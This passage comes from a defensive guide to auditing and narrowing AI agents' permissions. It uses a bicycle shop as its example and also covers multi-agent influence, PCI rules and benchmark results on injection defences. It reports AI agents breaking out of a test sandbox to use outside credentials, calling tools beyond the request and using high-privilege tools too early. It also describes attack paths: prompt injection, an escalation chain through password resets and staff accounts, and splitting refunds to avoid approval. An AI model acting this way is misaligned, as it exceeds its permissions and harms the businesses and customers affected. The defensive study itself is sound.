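- Google Cloud leaves out roles granted under a condition, and its recommendations ignore access that comes from access control lists, a separate way of granting permissions. It also uses machine learning to predict which unused permissions an account will need, partly from what other accounts use together. That is a guess at N, and the auditor shouldn't take the absence of a recommendation as evidence that the agent needs a permission.
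- Microsoft's 90-day check covers permissions for Microsoft Graph, its main programming interface. Microsoft's *Secure apps accessing non-Graph APIs using app governance* adds that the service also lists an app's other permissions. For apps connected to Salesforce it gives the date of last use, but it reserves the full permission list for Google Workspace.

Older guides may recommend Microsoft Entra Permissions Management, which Microsoft planned to retire on 1 October 2025 (Goldstein, 2025, *The Future of CIEM in Microsoft Defender for Cloud*).

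None of these reports shows which rows and columns an agent changed in an ordinary Postgres database. The company needs the database's own log for that, and Postgres doesn't log ordinary queries unless somebody turns on query logging before the audit period begins. An optional extension, pg_stat_statements, counts the queries each account runs. When its storage is full, it discards the least frequent queries, which an auditor most needs to spot rare but necessary work.

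The bicycle shop switched on logging 90 days ago. Since then, the agent has read 7 tables, updated 1 and issued refunds, so U contains 9 permissions.

An agent may not need a permission even if it has been used, and an attacker may have used it. For each write permission that has been used, the auditor should pick a few log entries and trace them back to a customer's request.

### Comparing the three sets

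The shop's owner and the auditor now go through the agent's duties and find one task that isn't in the logs. Each January, business customers ask for a statement of the past year's purchases, and the agent adds a row to a table of statement requests. N therefore contains 10 permissions.

| | Granted (G) | Used (U) | Latent | Needed (N) | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database reads | 12 | 7 | 5 | 7 | 5 |
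| Database writes | 36 | 1 | 35 | 2 | 34 |
| Payment writes | 6 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Total | 54 | 9 | 45 | 10 | 44 |

Of the 45 latent permissions, 40 are writes. A usage report would list the January task's access among them, and only someone who understands the business would know to take it off the list.

These totals count the agent's one database update as a single permission that it uses and needs. But the update applies to all 20 columns of the customer table, and the agent needs to change only the call-back time. If the auditor counts each column as a separate permission, G rises to 73 and the excess rises from 44 to 63. The 19 columns the agent doesn't need to change include the customer's email address, to which the shop sends password resets.

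The agent also needs to issue refunds, but its permission may cover any amount and any customer's purchase. For each write in N, the auditor should note which fields it can change, which values it can set and whose records it can affect.

### Calculating reach

G lists what the agent can do directly. To find out what an attacker could do with it, the auditor has to add whatever those permissions can be used to obtain:

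1. Start with G.
2. For each permission on the list, work out whether using it would yield another, for instance by creating an account, changing a role, resetting a password or reading a stored credential.
3. Add the new permissions to the list.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until a full round adds nothing.

In symbols, R₀ = G, and Rₖ₊₁ contains everything in Rₖ plus every permission that someone holding Rₖ could obtain. The reach is the first Rₖ that equals Rₖ₊₁. Each step can only add permissions, and the company's systems offer a finite number of them, so the calculation always ends. The order in which the auditor considers the permissions doesn't affect the result.

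The bicycle shop's 12 tables include one for staff accounts and one for settings, which holds the password for the courier's website. The payment service holds refunds above $200 until a manager approves them. Counting by table again, the rounds go like this:

| Round | New permissions | How the attacker gets them | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | The company granted them | 54 |
| 1 | Order with any customer's saved card | Update the customer's email address, then reset the password | 55 |
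| 1 | Approve refunds above $200; connect apps to the accounting software | Insert or update a staff account to make it a manager | 57 |
| 1 | Redirect parcels | Read the courier password in the settings table | 58 |
| 2 | Change suppliers' bank details; approve suppliers' bills | Connect an app to the accounting software | 60 |
| 3 | None | | 60 |

The total rises by only six, but those six include the two that could cost the shop the most. The auditor should report the list and use the total only to check the arithmetic.

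Running the calculation on N shows how much of the danger would remain if the agent had only the permissions it needs. The first round adds one to the 10 needed permissions, because permission to update the customer table includes its email column. If the update permission in N covers only the call-back column, the calculation adds nothing and the reach is 10.

The PCI Security Standards Council similarly treats an account as administrative if it can create or edit other accounts that perform administrative tasks. The support agent's database account would meet that description, even though nobody at the shop thinks of it as an administrator.

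Cloud tools can automatically find part of an integration's reach. Google Cloud reports when a program's account in one project can impersonate an account in another, and describes how a chain of these can lead from project to project. Microsoft maps attack paths that run through OAuth apps. AWS's last-accessed data omits PassRole, the permission to hand a role to an AWS service, which can then act with that role's powers. An auditor has to look for PassRole in the account's policies.

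These tools work within their own clouds, and none of them could infer that a row in the bicycle shop's staff table makes someone a manager. The auditor has to supply such facts, and if any are missing, the calculated reach will be too small. Asking the people who maintain each system "what could someone do with this?" usually reveals more of these facts than reading a list of permissions.

### When several agents' permissions combine

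An attacker can also use one agent to act through another, as in the attacks on ServiceNow's agents and Grok's wallet. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) shows how to check for this in advance. In its model, agent A can influence agent B if A can write to something that B reads, or if the two can exchange messages. Parisel treats every message channel as two-way because an agent that only hands out tasks still reads the replies, which can contain injected text.

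An agent's "effective autonomy" is its own permissions plus those of every agent it can influence, directly or through others. The auditor can calculate this by listing the agents it can influence directly, then adding the agents those can influence, and repeating until no new ones appear.

Suppose the bicycle shop also has a bookkeeping agent that reads the table of statement requests, prepares the statements, and can pay suppliers' bills. The support agent writes to that table, so its effective autonomy includes paying bills, even if the shop removes all but the 10 permissions it needs. Neither agent has a permission that would look wrong by itself.

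That doesn't prove an attack would work. An attacker could put instructions to the bookkeeping agent in a statement request that has a free-text note, but not in one that contains only a customer number and a year. Parisel presents the method as a worst-case screen, so the auditor has to inspect each link it finds.

#### Approvals that one agent can influence

Parisel also looks for pairs of agents in which one approves the other's actions. This can go wrong in two ways. The approving agent may be able to influence the agent that receives access, so that together they can authorise an action and carry it out. Or the agent that wants access may be able to influence the agent that decides whether to grant it.

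The paper gives an example of each from an invented company. In one, an agent writes evidence to a review queue, and a second agent reads the queue and decides whether to release something to the first. Both agents stay within Parisel's limit for a single agent, but the pair fails the check because the agent requesting the release also supplies the evidence for the decision.

#### Choosing which links to keep

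In a large company, nearly every agent may be able to influence some other. Parisel therefore keeps only the links between agents whose permissions lie far apart in the organisation. The method arranges the company's resources as a tree and finds the smallest unit that contains both of the resources in question. If that unit is D levels below the top, the distance between them is

2^−(2D+1) × a factor from 1 to 2 for sensitivity.

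Without the sensitivity factor, the distance is 1/2 for resources that share only the company as a whole, 1/8 for two departments in the same division, and 1/32 for two teams in the same department. Parisel's example keeps links with a distance of at least 0.21875 (1/8 multiplied by a sensitivity factor of 1.75), which includes a link between finance and engineering.

For financial records, this threshold is too high. One finance agent might edit suppliers' bank details while another pays their bills. If both work only with the finance department's records, the distance is at most 2 × 1/32, or 0.0625, so the method drops the link before it checks for dangerous pairs. An auditor concerned with payments should set the threshold to zero, which keeps every link. This is practical at ordinary sizes, since 20 agents with 54 permissions each require at most about 1.1 million comparisons, which take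 a computer seconds.

Parisel applies the theory to an invented company, so the paper doesn't show how many false alarms the theory would raise in a real one. The distance is also the same whether an agent reads a record or deletes it. There is better evidence for the underlying problem. Brauchler's list of common problems with agents at financial firms includes privileges that spread across systems and trust that one system inherits from another without validation.

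### Separation of duties

Accountants have long dealt with dangerous combinations of permissions through separation of duties, the principle that nobody should control two steps that are meant to check each other. The person who enters a supplier's bank details, for example, shouldn't also approve payments to that supplier.

To apply this to agents, the auditor writes down the pairs that must stay apart and looks for them in each agent's reach:

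| Pair to keep apart | In the support agent's G? | In its reach? |
|---|---|---|
| Issue a refund and approve a large one | No | Yes |
| Change a supplier's bank details and approve its bills | No | Yes |

The agent would pass on both if the auditor checked only G. The auditor should then check the combined permissions of any agents that can influence each other.

For this check, the auditor should also add an agent's permissions to those of each person who can instruct it. Suppose an employee enters bills and an agent approves them under its own account. The accounting software records two different accounts, so it doesn't flag a conflict. But if the employee can tell the agent what to approve, one person controls both steps.

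The PCI Security Standards Council advises against letting AI systems give management-level approvals, because they cannot accept responsibility. It allows them to provide input to a decision and to act once a person has approved. Under that guidance, the bookkeeping agent could prepare a payment, then send it once a named employee has approved it.

### The payment-card rules on application accounts

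Companies that handle payment card data have to follow the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (PCI DSS, 2024). The standard has separate rules for accounts used by programs, and the council says in its AI guidance that AI systems have to meet any PCI DSS requirements that apply to them.

*7.2.5 All application and system accounts and related access privileges*, WithPCI's copy of the requirement, limits these accounts to the privileges the program needs to operate. Requirement 7.2.5.1, which WithPCI also reproduces, requires the company to review the accounts periodically, correct any inappropriate access, and have management acknowledge that the remaining access is still appropriate. Both requirements became mandatory after 31 March 2025.

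According to myctrl.tools, the standard requires companies to review people's accounts at least every six months. It lets them set the interval for application accounts based on their own risk analysis. Reviewing agents less often than staff would be hard to justify, since strangers can influence what an agent does with its account. Reviewing agents every three months would also match the 90-day period of most usage reports.

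Another rule, 8.6.1, covers people who log in through a program's account. Its conditions, as listed by WithPCI, include management approval and a record that ties every action to an individual. An employee can do much the same by typing instructions to an agent, without logging in to its account. The company can serve the rule's purpose by logging who gave each instruction. The council's AI guidance goes further and recommends recording the prompts and the model's reasoning where possible.

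These rules cover card data but not supplier records or the general ledger, where an agent's mistake or an attacker's payment may do more harm. A company can apply the same review there too.

### Ranking the findings

An auditor who finds 44 excess permissions at one small shop needs to decide which to deal with first. The severity ratings in cloud reports are a poor guide. Google Cloud sensibly gives its highest ratings to public access and its broadest roles, but it rates every impersonation chain as low, so an auditor who sorts by severity would reach the chains last.

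For each permission, the auditor should ask how much harm one use could do, whether the company could undo it, and whether strangers can get text to the agent. The auditor should also recalculate the reach without the permission. At the bicycle shop, removing the right to insert staff accounts lowers the reach only from 60 to 59, because an attacker could still use the right to update accounts to make an existing one a manager. Removing both rights lowers it to 54. The auditor therefore has to treat permissions that give an attacker the same access as one finding.

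The shop's list might begin like this:

1. Inserting and updating staff accounts, which lead to the accounting software.
2. Changing customers' email addresses, which leads to their saved cards. A usage report would never flag it.
3. Sending payouts, which the agent doesn't need and the shop may be unable to reverse.
4. Reading the settings table, which contains the courier password.

Deleting orders comes lower if the shop has tested its backups, and higher if it hasn't. Unused reads of the product catalogue can wait.

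### Testing without the model

The previous steps produce a list of what the agent should be able to do. To test whether the list is right, the auditor sends requests with the agent's own credential, without going through the model.

An auditor who instead asked the agent to change a customer's email address might get a refusal even though the agent has permission to make the change. The refusal would show only that the model declined that wording on that occasion. The PCI Security Standards Council points out that an AI system may respond differently to the same input.

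Sending the requests directly to the agent's tools shows the most that someone who steers the model could do through them. Sending them straight to the database or payment service shows what someone who steals the credential could do. If a request fails in the first test but succeeds in the second, only the tool's code is blocking it.

The test needs records that belong to nobody. The bicycle shop could create two customers with "AUDIT TEST" in their names, with mailboxes and a payment card that the shop controls. The label lets staff recognise the records and remove them afterwards. The tests would then include:

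- Changing the first customer's call-back time. This should succeed. If it fails, the auditor may have the wrong credential, and the other refusals prove nothing.
- Changing the first customer's email address. The agent doesn't need this, so success confirms an excess permission.
- Changing the second customer's call-back time through the tool while signed in as the first. Success means that the tool doesn't check whose record it is changing.
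- Refunding a $1 purchase that the shop made with its own card, then trying to refund $2.

Some permissions are too dangerous to use even once. To test a write permission in Postgres without saving the change, the auditor can make the change inside a transaction and then roll it back. The change may still trigger an email or a message to another system before the rollback. For payouts, the auditor can read the key's settings and leave the permission untested.

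Auditing in a test system is safer, but the results may not match the live system. Payment services commonly issue separate keys for test mode, and a copy of a database may have different grants. The auditor still has to compare the test credential's permissions with those of the live one.

The auditor should extract U before testing, because tests can show up as use in the usage data. AWS counts refused attempts as access, so even a failed test resets the date of last use. Google Cloud has a function for checking which permissions an account has, and it counts every permission checked this way as used. An auditor who ran that check first would find almost no latent privilege for the next 90 days. The auditor should record the date of each test in the audit record so that the next auditor can discount the use it created.

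### Repeating the audit

The finished audit describes the permissions on one day. Parisel's procedure repeats the calculation whenever permissions, resources or approval steps change, and the cases suggest a more specific list of occasions:

- Somebody adds a tool, or a vendor changes one.
- The agent's account joins a group, or the company moves to another subscription plan.
- Another agent starts to read what this one writes.
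- A developer adds a column to a table. In Postgres, an account that may update the whole table can update the new column at once.
- The owner leaves or the agent's job changes.

Some grants expand without any of these. Microsoft lets a blueprint pass on to its agents all the delegated scopes it holds for a service, so the agents automatically receive any scope added later. Microsoft recommends listing the scopes individually instead.

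A company can catch much of this with a small program that reads G from each target system every night, compares it with the version the owner last approved, and sends the owner any additions. The program can't detect a change in N, such as when the agent stops performing a task, so the scheduled review with the owner is still necessary.

Nandakumara told Zorz that companies put off defining what a new agent may do until they understand it better, and "that day rarely comes". Scheduling the first audit in advance, perhaps for 90 days after the agent starts work, would give them a deadline and time to collect usage data.

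## How to cut the permissions

The bicycle shop's support agent holds 54 permissions and needs 10. The shop can revoke the other 44 with a few commands in the database and the payment service, starting with the permissions at the top of the auditor's list. The remaining 10 still allow damage, because one covers every column of the customer table and another covers refunds of any amount. Narrowing those permissions takes more work than revoking the unused ones.

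### Separate accounts for reading and writing

The agent mostly answers questions, which requires no write access. The shop can give it one database account that reads the seven tables it needs and another that makes its two kinds of change. While the agent is using the reading account to look up an order, injected text can't make it alter a record.

This works only if ordinary software, rather than the model, chooses the account. If the model can call tools that use either account at any time, an attacker can steer it to the one that can write. The shop could start every conversation with the read-only account and connect the other only after the customer presses a "request a call" button. That gives customers an extra step and the shop another password to protect. Like Supabase's read-only mode, a read-only account doesn't keep data private.

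### Narrow actions with limits on their values

The account with write access shouldn't run whatever SQL the model composes. It should be limited to narrow tools, such as a "set call-back time" tool that accepts only a time. Narrow tools also keep the safeguards that a company has built into its software. Parkinson and colleagues describe a task involving an employee's manager. The ordinary tools make the change through the personnel system's validation, notifications and audit log, while a direct SQL update skips the validation.

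A developer has to write and maintain each narrow tool, and customers will ask for things that no tool covers. The shop can pass those requests to staff and add a tool if the same request keeps coming up.

Each remaining write then needs a limit on its values:

| What the agent may do | Limit | Where the limit applies |
|---|---|---|
| Update a customer | Call-back column only, in the signed-in customer's row | Database permissions and row-level security |
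| Issue a refund | No more than the customer paid, back to the original card, up to a daily total | A small refund service that holds the payment key |
| Request a yearly statement | A customer number and a year, with no free text | Column types in the table |
| Pay a supplier (bookkeeping agent) | Only bank accounts on a list that the agent can't edit | The bank or the accounting software |

The daily limit on total refunds matters because the payment service requires a manager's approval only for refunds above $200. Without the limit, an attacker could split a theft into 50 refunds of $199 and take $9,950.

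If the payment key is kept in a separate refund service, someone who steals the agent's credential can only request refunds within that service's limits. The shop has to keep the service running, and an employee has to handle legitimate refunds that fall outside the limits. Developers may have to add checks on the values passed to tools, because several common agent frameworks only control which tools a model can call by default.

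A company can also limit what a tool returns. The survey *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) treats this as a separate level of least privilege and suggests redacting sensitive fields before the model receives them. For example, the shop's order lookup could return the delivery date but not the customer's address.

### Tokens that last for one task

A stolen token works until it expires or somebody revokes it. The attackers who stole Drift's tokens were active in Salesforce for at least ten days. A company can instead issue a new token for each task, with only the permissions that task needs, and set it to expire after a few minutes.

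An agent can pass every permission check and still have too much power if its permissions stay valid after their last use. *CreepScope* (2026) treats passing the checks and having too much power as separate properties. Short-lived tokens reduce the excess power, which ordinary checks miss, by expiring soon after they are issued. They don't stop an injection that arrives during the task. The service that issues the tokens also becomes a target, since whoever controls it can issue tokens for anything.

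The MCP standard recommends starting with minimal scopes and requesting more when needed, according to *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026). As its title suggests, there may be no single smallest scope. Suppose an agent has to tell a customer when a parcel will arrive. It could do this with permission to read either all orders or all messages from couriers. Neither permission includes the other, so somebody has to decide which would do more harm if an attacker gained it.

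Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, automated that decision for assistants connected to services such as Gmail and Slack. Their system works like this:

1. The agent submits a plan of the operations it wants to perform.
2. A solver finds the least costly set of OAuth scopes that covers the plan, treating a scope that allows more operations as more sensitive.
3. The system asks the user to grant any scope that is missing.
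4. It forwards only the operations that the granted scopes allow, and the agent never receives the user's credentials.

The checks added 1–6% to the running time. Counting operations is a crude measure of danger, because a scope with three ways to send money would rank as less dangerous than one with ten ways to read a calendar.

The researchers also had language models pick the scopes. Commercial models found the minimal set in 70–83% of cases, and their mistakes were mostly scopes that were too broad. A company that uses a model to draft a permission list should check the draft.

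When Zhu and colleagues applied their solver to the connectors in ChatGPT and Claude, they found six that requested more access than they needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested access to 50 operations when 32 would have been enough. It could change and delete email, although the interface advertised only reading. OpenAI may have narrowed the connector's access since.

### Approval for a few kinds of write

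Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers suggested that people approve requests carelessly when they see too many. Zhu and colleagues simulated three months of Gmail use and found confirmation rates of 18–60%, depending on how cautious the simulated user was. Few people would carefully read as many requests as those rates imply.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) requires approval only when an agent's permissions grow. A model reads the user's request and writes rules about which tools the agent may call and what values it may pass to them. After each tool result, the model can propose new rules. An ordinary program then checks whether the new rules allow anything the old ones didn't. If they do, someone has to approve them; otherwise they take effect immediately.

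One paper gives the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that arrived by email. The list includes a post on Slack, for which the agent needs a new permission. One of the emails it reads next contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, which would also need a new permission. Only 6% of rule changes in the paper's tests required approval, but the person approving them still has to distinguish the legitimate request from the injected one.

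The bicycle shop could require approval for refunds above the limit, new payees and changes to staff accounts. The approver should see the amount and account number that the software will use, not the model's summary of them. Approval causes delays, so a refund requested on Saturday night may wait until Monday.

### Changes the company can undo

Models sometimes make a permanent change when a temporary one would do. ToolPrivBench, a set of 544 simulated tasks by Yang and colleagues, tests for this and four other kinds of unnecessary power. In the tasks for this kind, MiniMax-M2.7 used a high-privilege tool too early in 52.7% of cases, GPT-5.2 in 16.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6.6%. All three models had a higher rate for this kind than for any of the other four.

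The shop can reduce the harm by making changes reversible:

- Replace deletion with a "deleted" mark that hides the record.
- Copy the old value of every changed row into a history table that the agent's account can't alter.
- Delay changes that can't be undone, as Railway now does for 48 hours when a program deletes a volume.
- Keep backups under a credential that the agent can't reach, and regularly restore one to a spare server to check that it works.

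The history table lets the shop reverse only what the agent did, whereas restoring last night's backup also erases today's legitimate orders. But deleting the database would delete the history table too, so the shop still needs backups.

These measures take storage and staff time, and a customer may have a legal right to permanent deletion. They also can't recall a bank transfer or data that has reached an attacker, so payments and outgoing messages need limits set in advance.

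### Whose permissions the agent should use

An agent can act under its user's account or its own, and security specialists disagree about which is safer.

An agent that runs under the user's account can see and change only what the company already allows that employee to, so the employee can't use it to do anything they couldn't do directly. The company also has no second set of rules to maintain. But the agent gets the permissions the user never uses as well, and in Oso's study even active workers left 83% of their permissions unused.

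Michael Scott, security chief at the data-access vendor Immuta, argues in Help Net Security's *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months* that agents should be treated as lower-trust identities. He says they find ways to finish a task that nobody anticipated when granting the permissions. An agent with its own account can be limited to what its job requires, even if its user has much broader permissions. Microsoft also recommends a separate identity for each agent, although the agent in its invoice scenario queries supplier records with the analyst's permissions.

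Scott acknowledges that one agent may work for several employees with different permissions. If the agent's account has every permission the most senior employee needs, the others can use those permissions through the agent.

A company can avoid both problems by allowing only what the user and the agent may both do. Suppose the bicycle shop has an internal assistant that a clerk and a manager share:

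| Permission | Clerk | Manager | Agent's account | Clerk using the agent | Manager using the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read orders | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Approve large refunds | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Edit the price list | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Read staff salaries | No | Yes | No | No | No |

The last two columns show the result of applying both limits. If the agent had all of the manager's permissions, injected text could make it edit prices or reveal salaries, and if it used only its own account, the clerk could approve large refunds through it.

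MiniScope uses the customer's real credentials, but only within the permissions the customer has granted to the agent. *Improving Google A2A Protocol* (2025) describes a proposal to extend OAuth with agent-specific credentials, whose scopes an auditor can check. When one agent hands work to another, the company should apply both agents' limits so that the handover never adds permissions.

The combined rule works only if the target system gets the user's identity from the login system. It doesn't work for jobs that run at night with no user, so those need their own accounts with narrow permissions. Customers are harder to cover because they usually have no account in the company's database. The company has to specify what customers may do to their own records and check ownership on every call. Meta's support assistant lacked this ownership check. The rule also doesn't remove unneeded permissions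 that both the user and the agent have.

### What prompting and training change

ToolPrivBench showed that many models don't reliably choose the least powerful tool that can do the job, and that they choose more powerful ones after a tool fails. Surplus permissions therefore matter even when nobody is attacking.

Ordinary safety training doesn't stop agents from using high-privilege tools too early. Yang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to refuse harmful requests. Its harmfulness score fell from 41.9 to 6.7, but the share of tasks in which it used a high-privilege tool too early rose from 50.4% to 60.7%.

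Training aimed at the problem worked better. The researchers showed models examples of careful tool choice, then rewarded them for finishing tasks with low-privilege tools and penalised early use of powerful ones. The rate for Qwen3-8B fell from 64.9% to 27.0%, and its scores on general tests changed little. Companies that rent a commercial model can't usually retrain it this way, and 27% would still be too high to rely on.

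Anyone can use prompts to discourage a model from using powerful tools. In tests by Parkinson and colleagues, labelling each tool with its power mostly delayed the use of powerful ones. With labels alone, the share of tasks in which Qwen3.5-397B used a powerful tool too early fell by 19.3 percentage points, but the share in which it used one after trying all the others rose by 15.1 points. An instruction to follow least privilege and retry failed tools did more to prevent the use of powerful tools. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed more tasks without a powerful tool when given only the instruction than when given both the instruction and labels.

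#### Actions beyond the request

*OVERACT* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents retrieve private data that nobody requested. For example, a banking agent asked for a balance, which takes one call, might also fetch card details. The benchmark has 720 requests in eight fields, including banking and healthcare, with six tools in each field. Each request comes in precise, moderate and vague versions that require the same tools.

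All seven models called more tools than necessary, from 1.18 times as many for DeepSeek-v3 to 2.39 times for DeepSeek-v4-Pro. The ratio was close to 1 for precise requests and about 2.7 for vague ones. "Necessary" is strictly defined as what the user's words literally require, but human reviewers still judged 71.2% of a sample of 340 surplus calls unwanted and 11.8% wanted.

Giving the models an exact list of permitted tools nearly eliminated unnecessary calls without reducing the number of necessary ones. When the list also included unnecessary tools, the models used them roughly in proportion to their number. Even a few extra tools therefore remove much of the list's benefit.

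An exact list requires someone to know in advance what each request needs. The researchers instead had models justify each planned call and then remove the unjustified ones. This cut their measure of unnecessary access to private data by 43%, but it also lowered the share of necessary tools called from 94% to 89%. Asking for justifications without removing the unjustified calls increased unnecessary access.

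### Checking each call on AgentDojo

Attacks are a harder test than careless tool choice. Researchers often measure defences with *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a simulated set of services covering office work, Slack, travel and banking. It has 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals. Pairing each task with every attacker goal in the same field gives 629 test cases. In each case, the attacker's text is in something the agent reads, such as an email or a web page. Ordinary code then checks the simulated accounts to determine whether the agent finished the task and whether the attacker succeeded.

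The banking part has 16 tasks, 9 attacker goals and 11 tools. In one task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file. One attacker goal is to make the agent send as much money as possible to another account.

AgentDojo includes a simple defence called the tool filter. Before the agent reads any outside data, a model picks the tools the user's task requires, and the software removes the rest. If the user wants a summary of a bank statement, the agent has no tool for sending money. The filter works well because many tasks only read data, while the attacks need to write or send something.

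Issuing permissions per task can't prevent theft when the user wants to pay a bill, because the attacker needs the same payment tool. A limit on payees could still block it. In 17% of the test cases from Debenedetti and colleagues, the tools needed for the task are also enough for the attack. They also warn that injected text could tell an agent to wait until a later task supplies the right tools, so a company that issues permissions per task should also clear the agent's conversation between tasks.

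#### What further checks add

Shavit (2026), in *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, compared the tool filter with stricter checks. Shavit works for Silverfort, which sells identity security. In this system, a model reads only the user's request and the tool list, then writes a plan of the tools, values and order that the task needs. Ordinary code compares every call with that plan. Shavit applied the checks to recorded runs of a 2024 version of GPT-4o, using 76 tasks kept apart from those used for design:

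| Check | Attacks that succeed | Honest tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | None |
| Planned tools only | 9.6% | 16.2% |
| Planned tools only, private lookups exempt | 9.6% | 8.8% |
| Planned tools and values, private lookups exempt | 4.3% | 8.8% |
| Planned tools, values and order | 2.0% | 31.1% |

A private lookup reads the user's own data and sends nothing outside. Exempting these lookups from the check nearly halved the number of blocked tasks without letting more attacks succeed. Also exempting web page requests would be a mistake, because an agent can hide data in a web address. When Shavit tried that with the strictest check, successful attacks rose from 2.0% to 5.8%.

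The fourth row looks like the best compromise, but the system flagged another 16.6% of honest tasks for review because a value didn't match the plan. Enforcing the order of steps made far more honest tasks fail and improved security only slightly.

With the built-in tool filter, 6.5% of attacks on the same tasks succeeded. When nobody attacked, the agent completed 69.7% of tasks with the filter and 67.1% without any defence. Those figures come from complete runs, whereas Shavit's checks were applied to recordings, in which the agent can't look for a way around a blocked call. A company should therefore try the simple filter before building anything more elaborate.

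Shi and colleagues got a less favourable result for the filter, finding that agents completed fewer tasks with it than with Progent, though they used a different version of GPT-4o and slightly different attacks. Progent cut the share of attacks that succeeded on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, even with every request for more permissions approved automatically. When a security-conscious person reviewed the rules, no attack succeeded.

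### Relying on models that resist injection

All these results come from models that follow injected text fairly often. When Shavit ran a small live test with GPT-5.2 and no defence, none of the 20 attacks succeeded. A company might reasonably ask why it should restrict an agent that already ignores injected text.

In the best recent test results, prompt injection attacks rarely succeed. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, published with the model in summer 2026, includes a test by the security firm Gray Swan. thespacelab.tv's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) reports that a single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time and at least one of 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, compared with 20.0% after 15 attempts for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* describes a separate test of agents that use a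 web browser. Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 3.7% of the time without extra safeguards and in none of 129 scenarios with them. One of those safeguards blocks dangerous actions before they run, so part of the improvement comes from restricting the agent.

A small rate can add up over many attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

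1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

At 0.2% per attempt, that gives 18% after 100 attempts and 86% after 1,000. But attempts aren't independent, as the measured figures show. Those for Claude Opus 4.5, from 2025, come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*:

| Model and number of attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, 10 attempts | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 100 attempts | 99% | 63% |
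| Claude Opus 5, 15 attempts | 3.0% | 2.0% |

The formula gives too high a number, probably because some set-ups resist nearly every attack while others fail quickly. So 86% is a pessimistic estimate for one company facing 1,000 attempts. But an attacker who learns from each failure could succeed more often than a fixed set of test attacks.

The average number of successes doesn't depend on whether the attempts are independent. An attacker who submits one message to each of 1,000 companies, with a 0.2% chance at each, can expect to get into two. With 15 attempts at each company, the measured chance rises to 2.0%, and the attacker can expect to get into 20. Sending support tickets takes almost no effort, so even these odds may be worthwhile if the agents can issue refunds.

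A result of zero also doesn't prove that the true success rate is zero. If the true rate were 2.3%, a test of 129 independent scenarios would still have about a 5% chance of recording no success. With Shavit's 20 runs, a true rate of 14% would give about the same chance.

Better models reduce the danger, and a company should use them. But resistance to prompt injection wouldn't have stopped the Drift thefts, BodySnatcher or the Instagram takeovers.

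Models can also misuse surplus access without an attacker, as PocketOS found. Anthropic tests for this with more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to confine the model. Most of the tasks can be solved only by escaping it. Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, used credentials or files outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). That is a large improvement, but removing a surplus credential prevents the model from using it at all.

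### What tight permissions cost in completed tasks

The opposite objection is that an agent with tight permissions can't do its job. The experiments measured this, with mixed results:

| Restriction | Measure | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo's tool filter, GPT-4o | Tasks completed | 67.1% | 69.7% |
| Shavit's planned tools and values, lookups exempt | Tasks completed (estimate) | 67.1% | 48.7–61.4% |
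| Removing unjustified calls, Zhang and colleagues | Necessary tools called | 94% | 89% |
| Instruction and labels, Qwen3.5-397B | Tasks completed | 96.0% | 90.4% |
| Instruction and labels, DeepSeek-v3.2 | Tasks completed | 66.7% | 82.0% |

In the second row, the lower figure applies if every flagged task fails, and the higher one applies if a reviewer approves the legitimate ones. Both are based on the agent giving up after a blocked call, so the real loss may be smaller.

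Removing a permission that the work never needs does not affect the work. The losses in Shavit's test arose when the plan was wrong about what a task needed. At least 15% of honest tasks required a tool that the plan had left out, often because the agent learned what to do only after reading something. An agent with a fixed job, such as the bicycle shop's, is easier to plan for than an assistant that has to carry out whatever instructions arrive by email.

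Some failures that look like the result of tight permissions happen because the agent doesn't retry after a temporary error. In tests by Parkinson and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed only 19.9% of the ToolPrivBench tasks. It usually tried each ordinary tool once, got a temporary error from each, and reported the failure instead of using a more powerful tool. A second attempt with any of the ordinary tools would have worked. A company can fix this by having its software retry after temporary errors, without giving the agent more permissions.

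Evidence also suggests that removing surplus permissions does little harm in practice. *SkillScope* (2026) examined 68,312 agent skills, which are packages of instructions and code that people add to an agent, and found 6,590 that did more than their task required. With those skills restricted, the researchers triggered 88.56% fewer unnecessary actions, and the skills still completed legitimate tasks.

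Before a company enforces new limits, it can measure how many honest requests they would block. The bicycle shop could run the limits for a month in a mode that only records what they would have blocked. If they would have stopped 12 of 1,000 honest requests, the owner can look at those 12 and decide which limits to loosen and which requests to send to staff. The month should include a rare job such as the January statements, or the shop should run one as a test. Once the limits are in force, the system should alert the agent's owner when it blocks a request, so that the owner can add the missing permission instead of restoring the old account.
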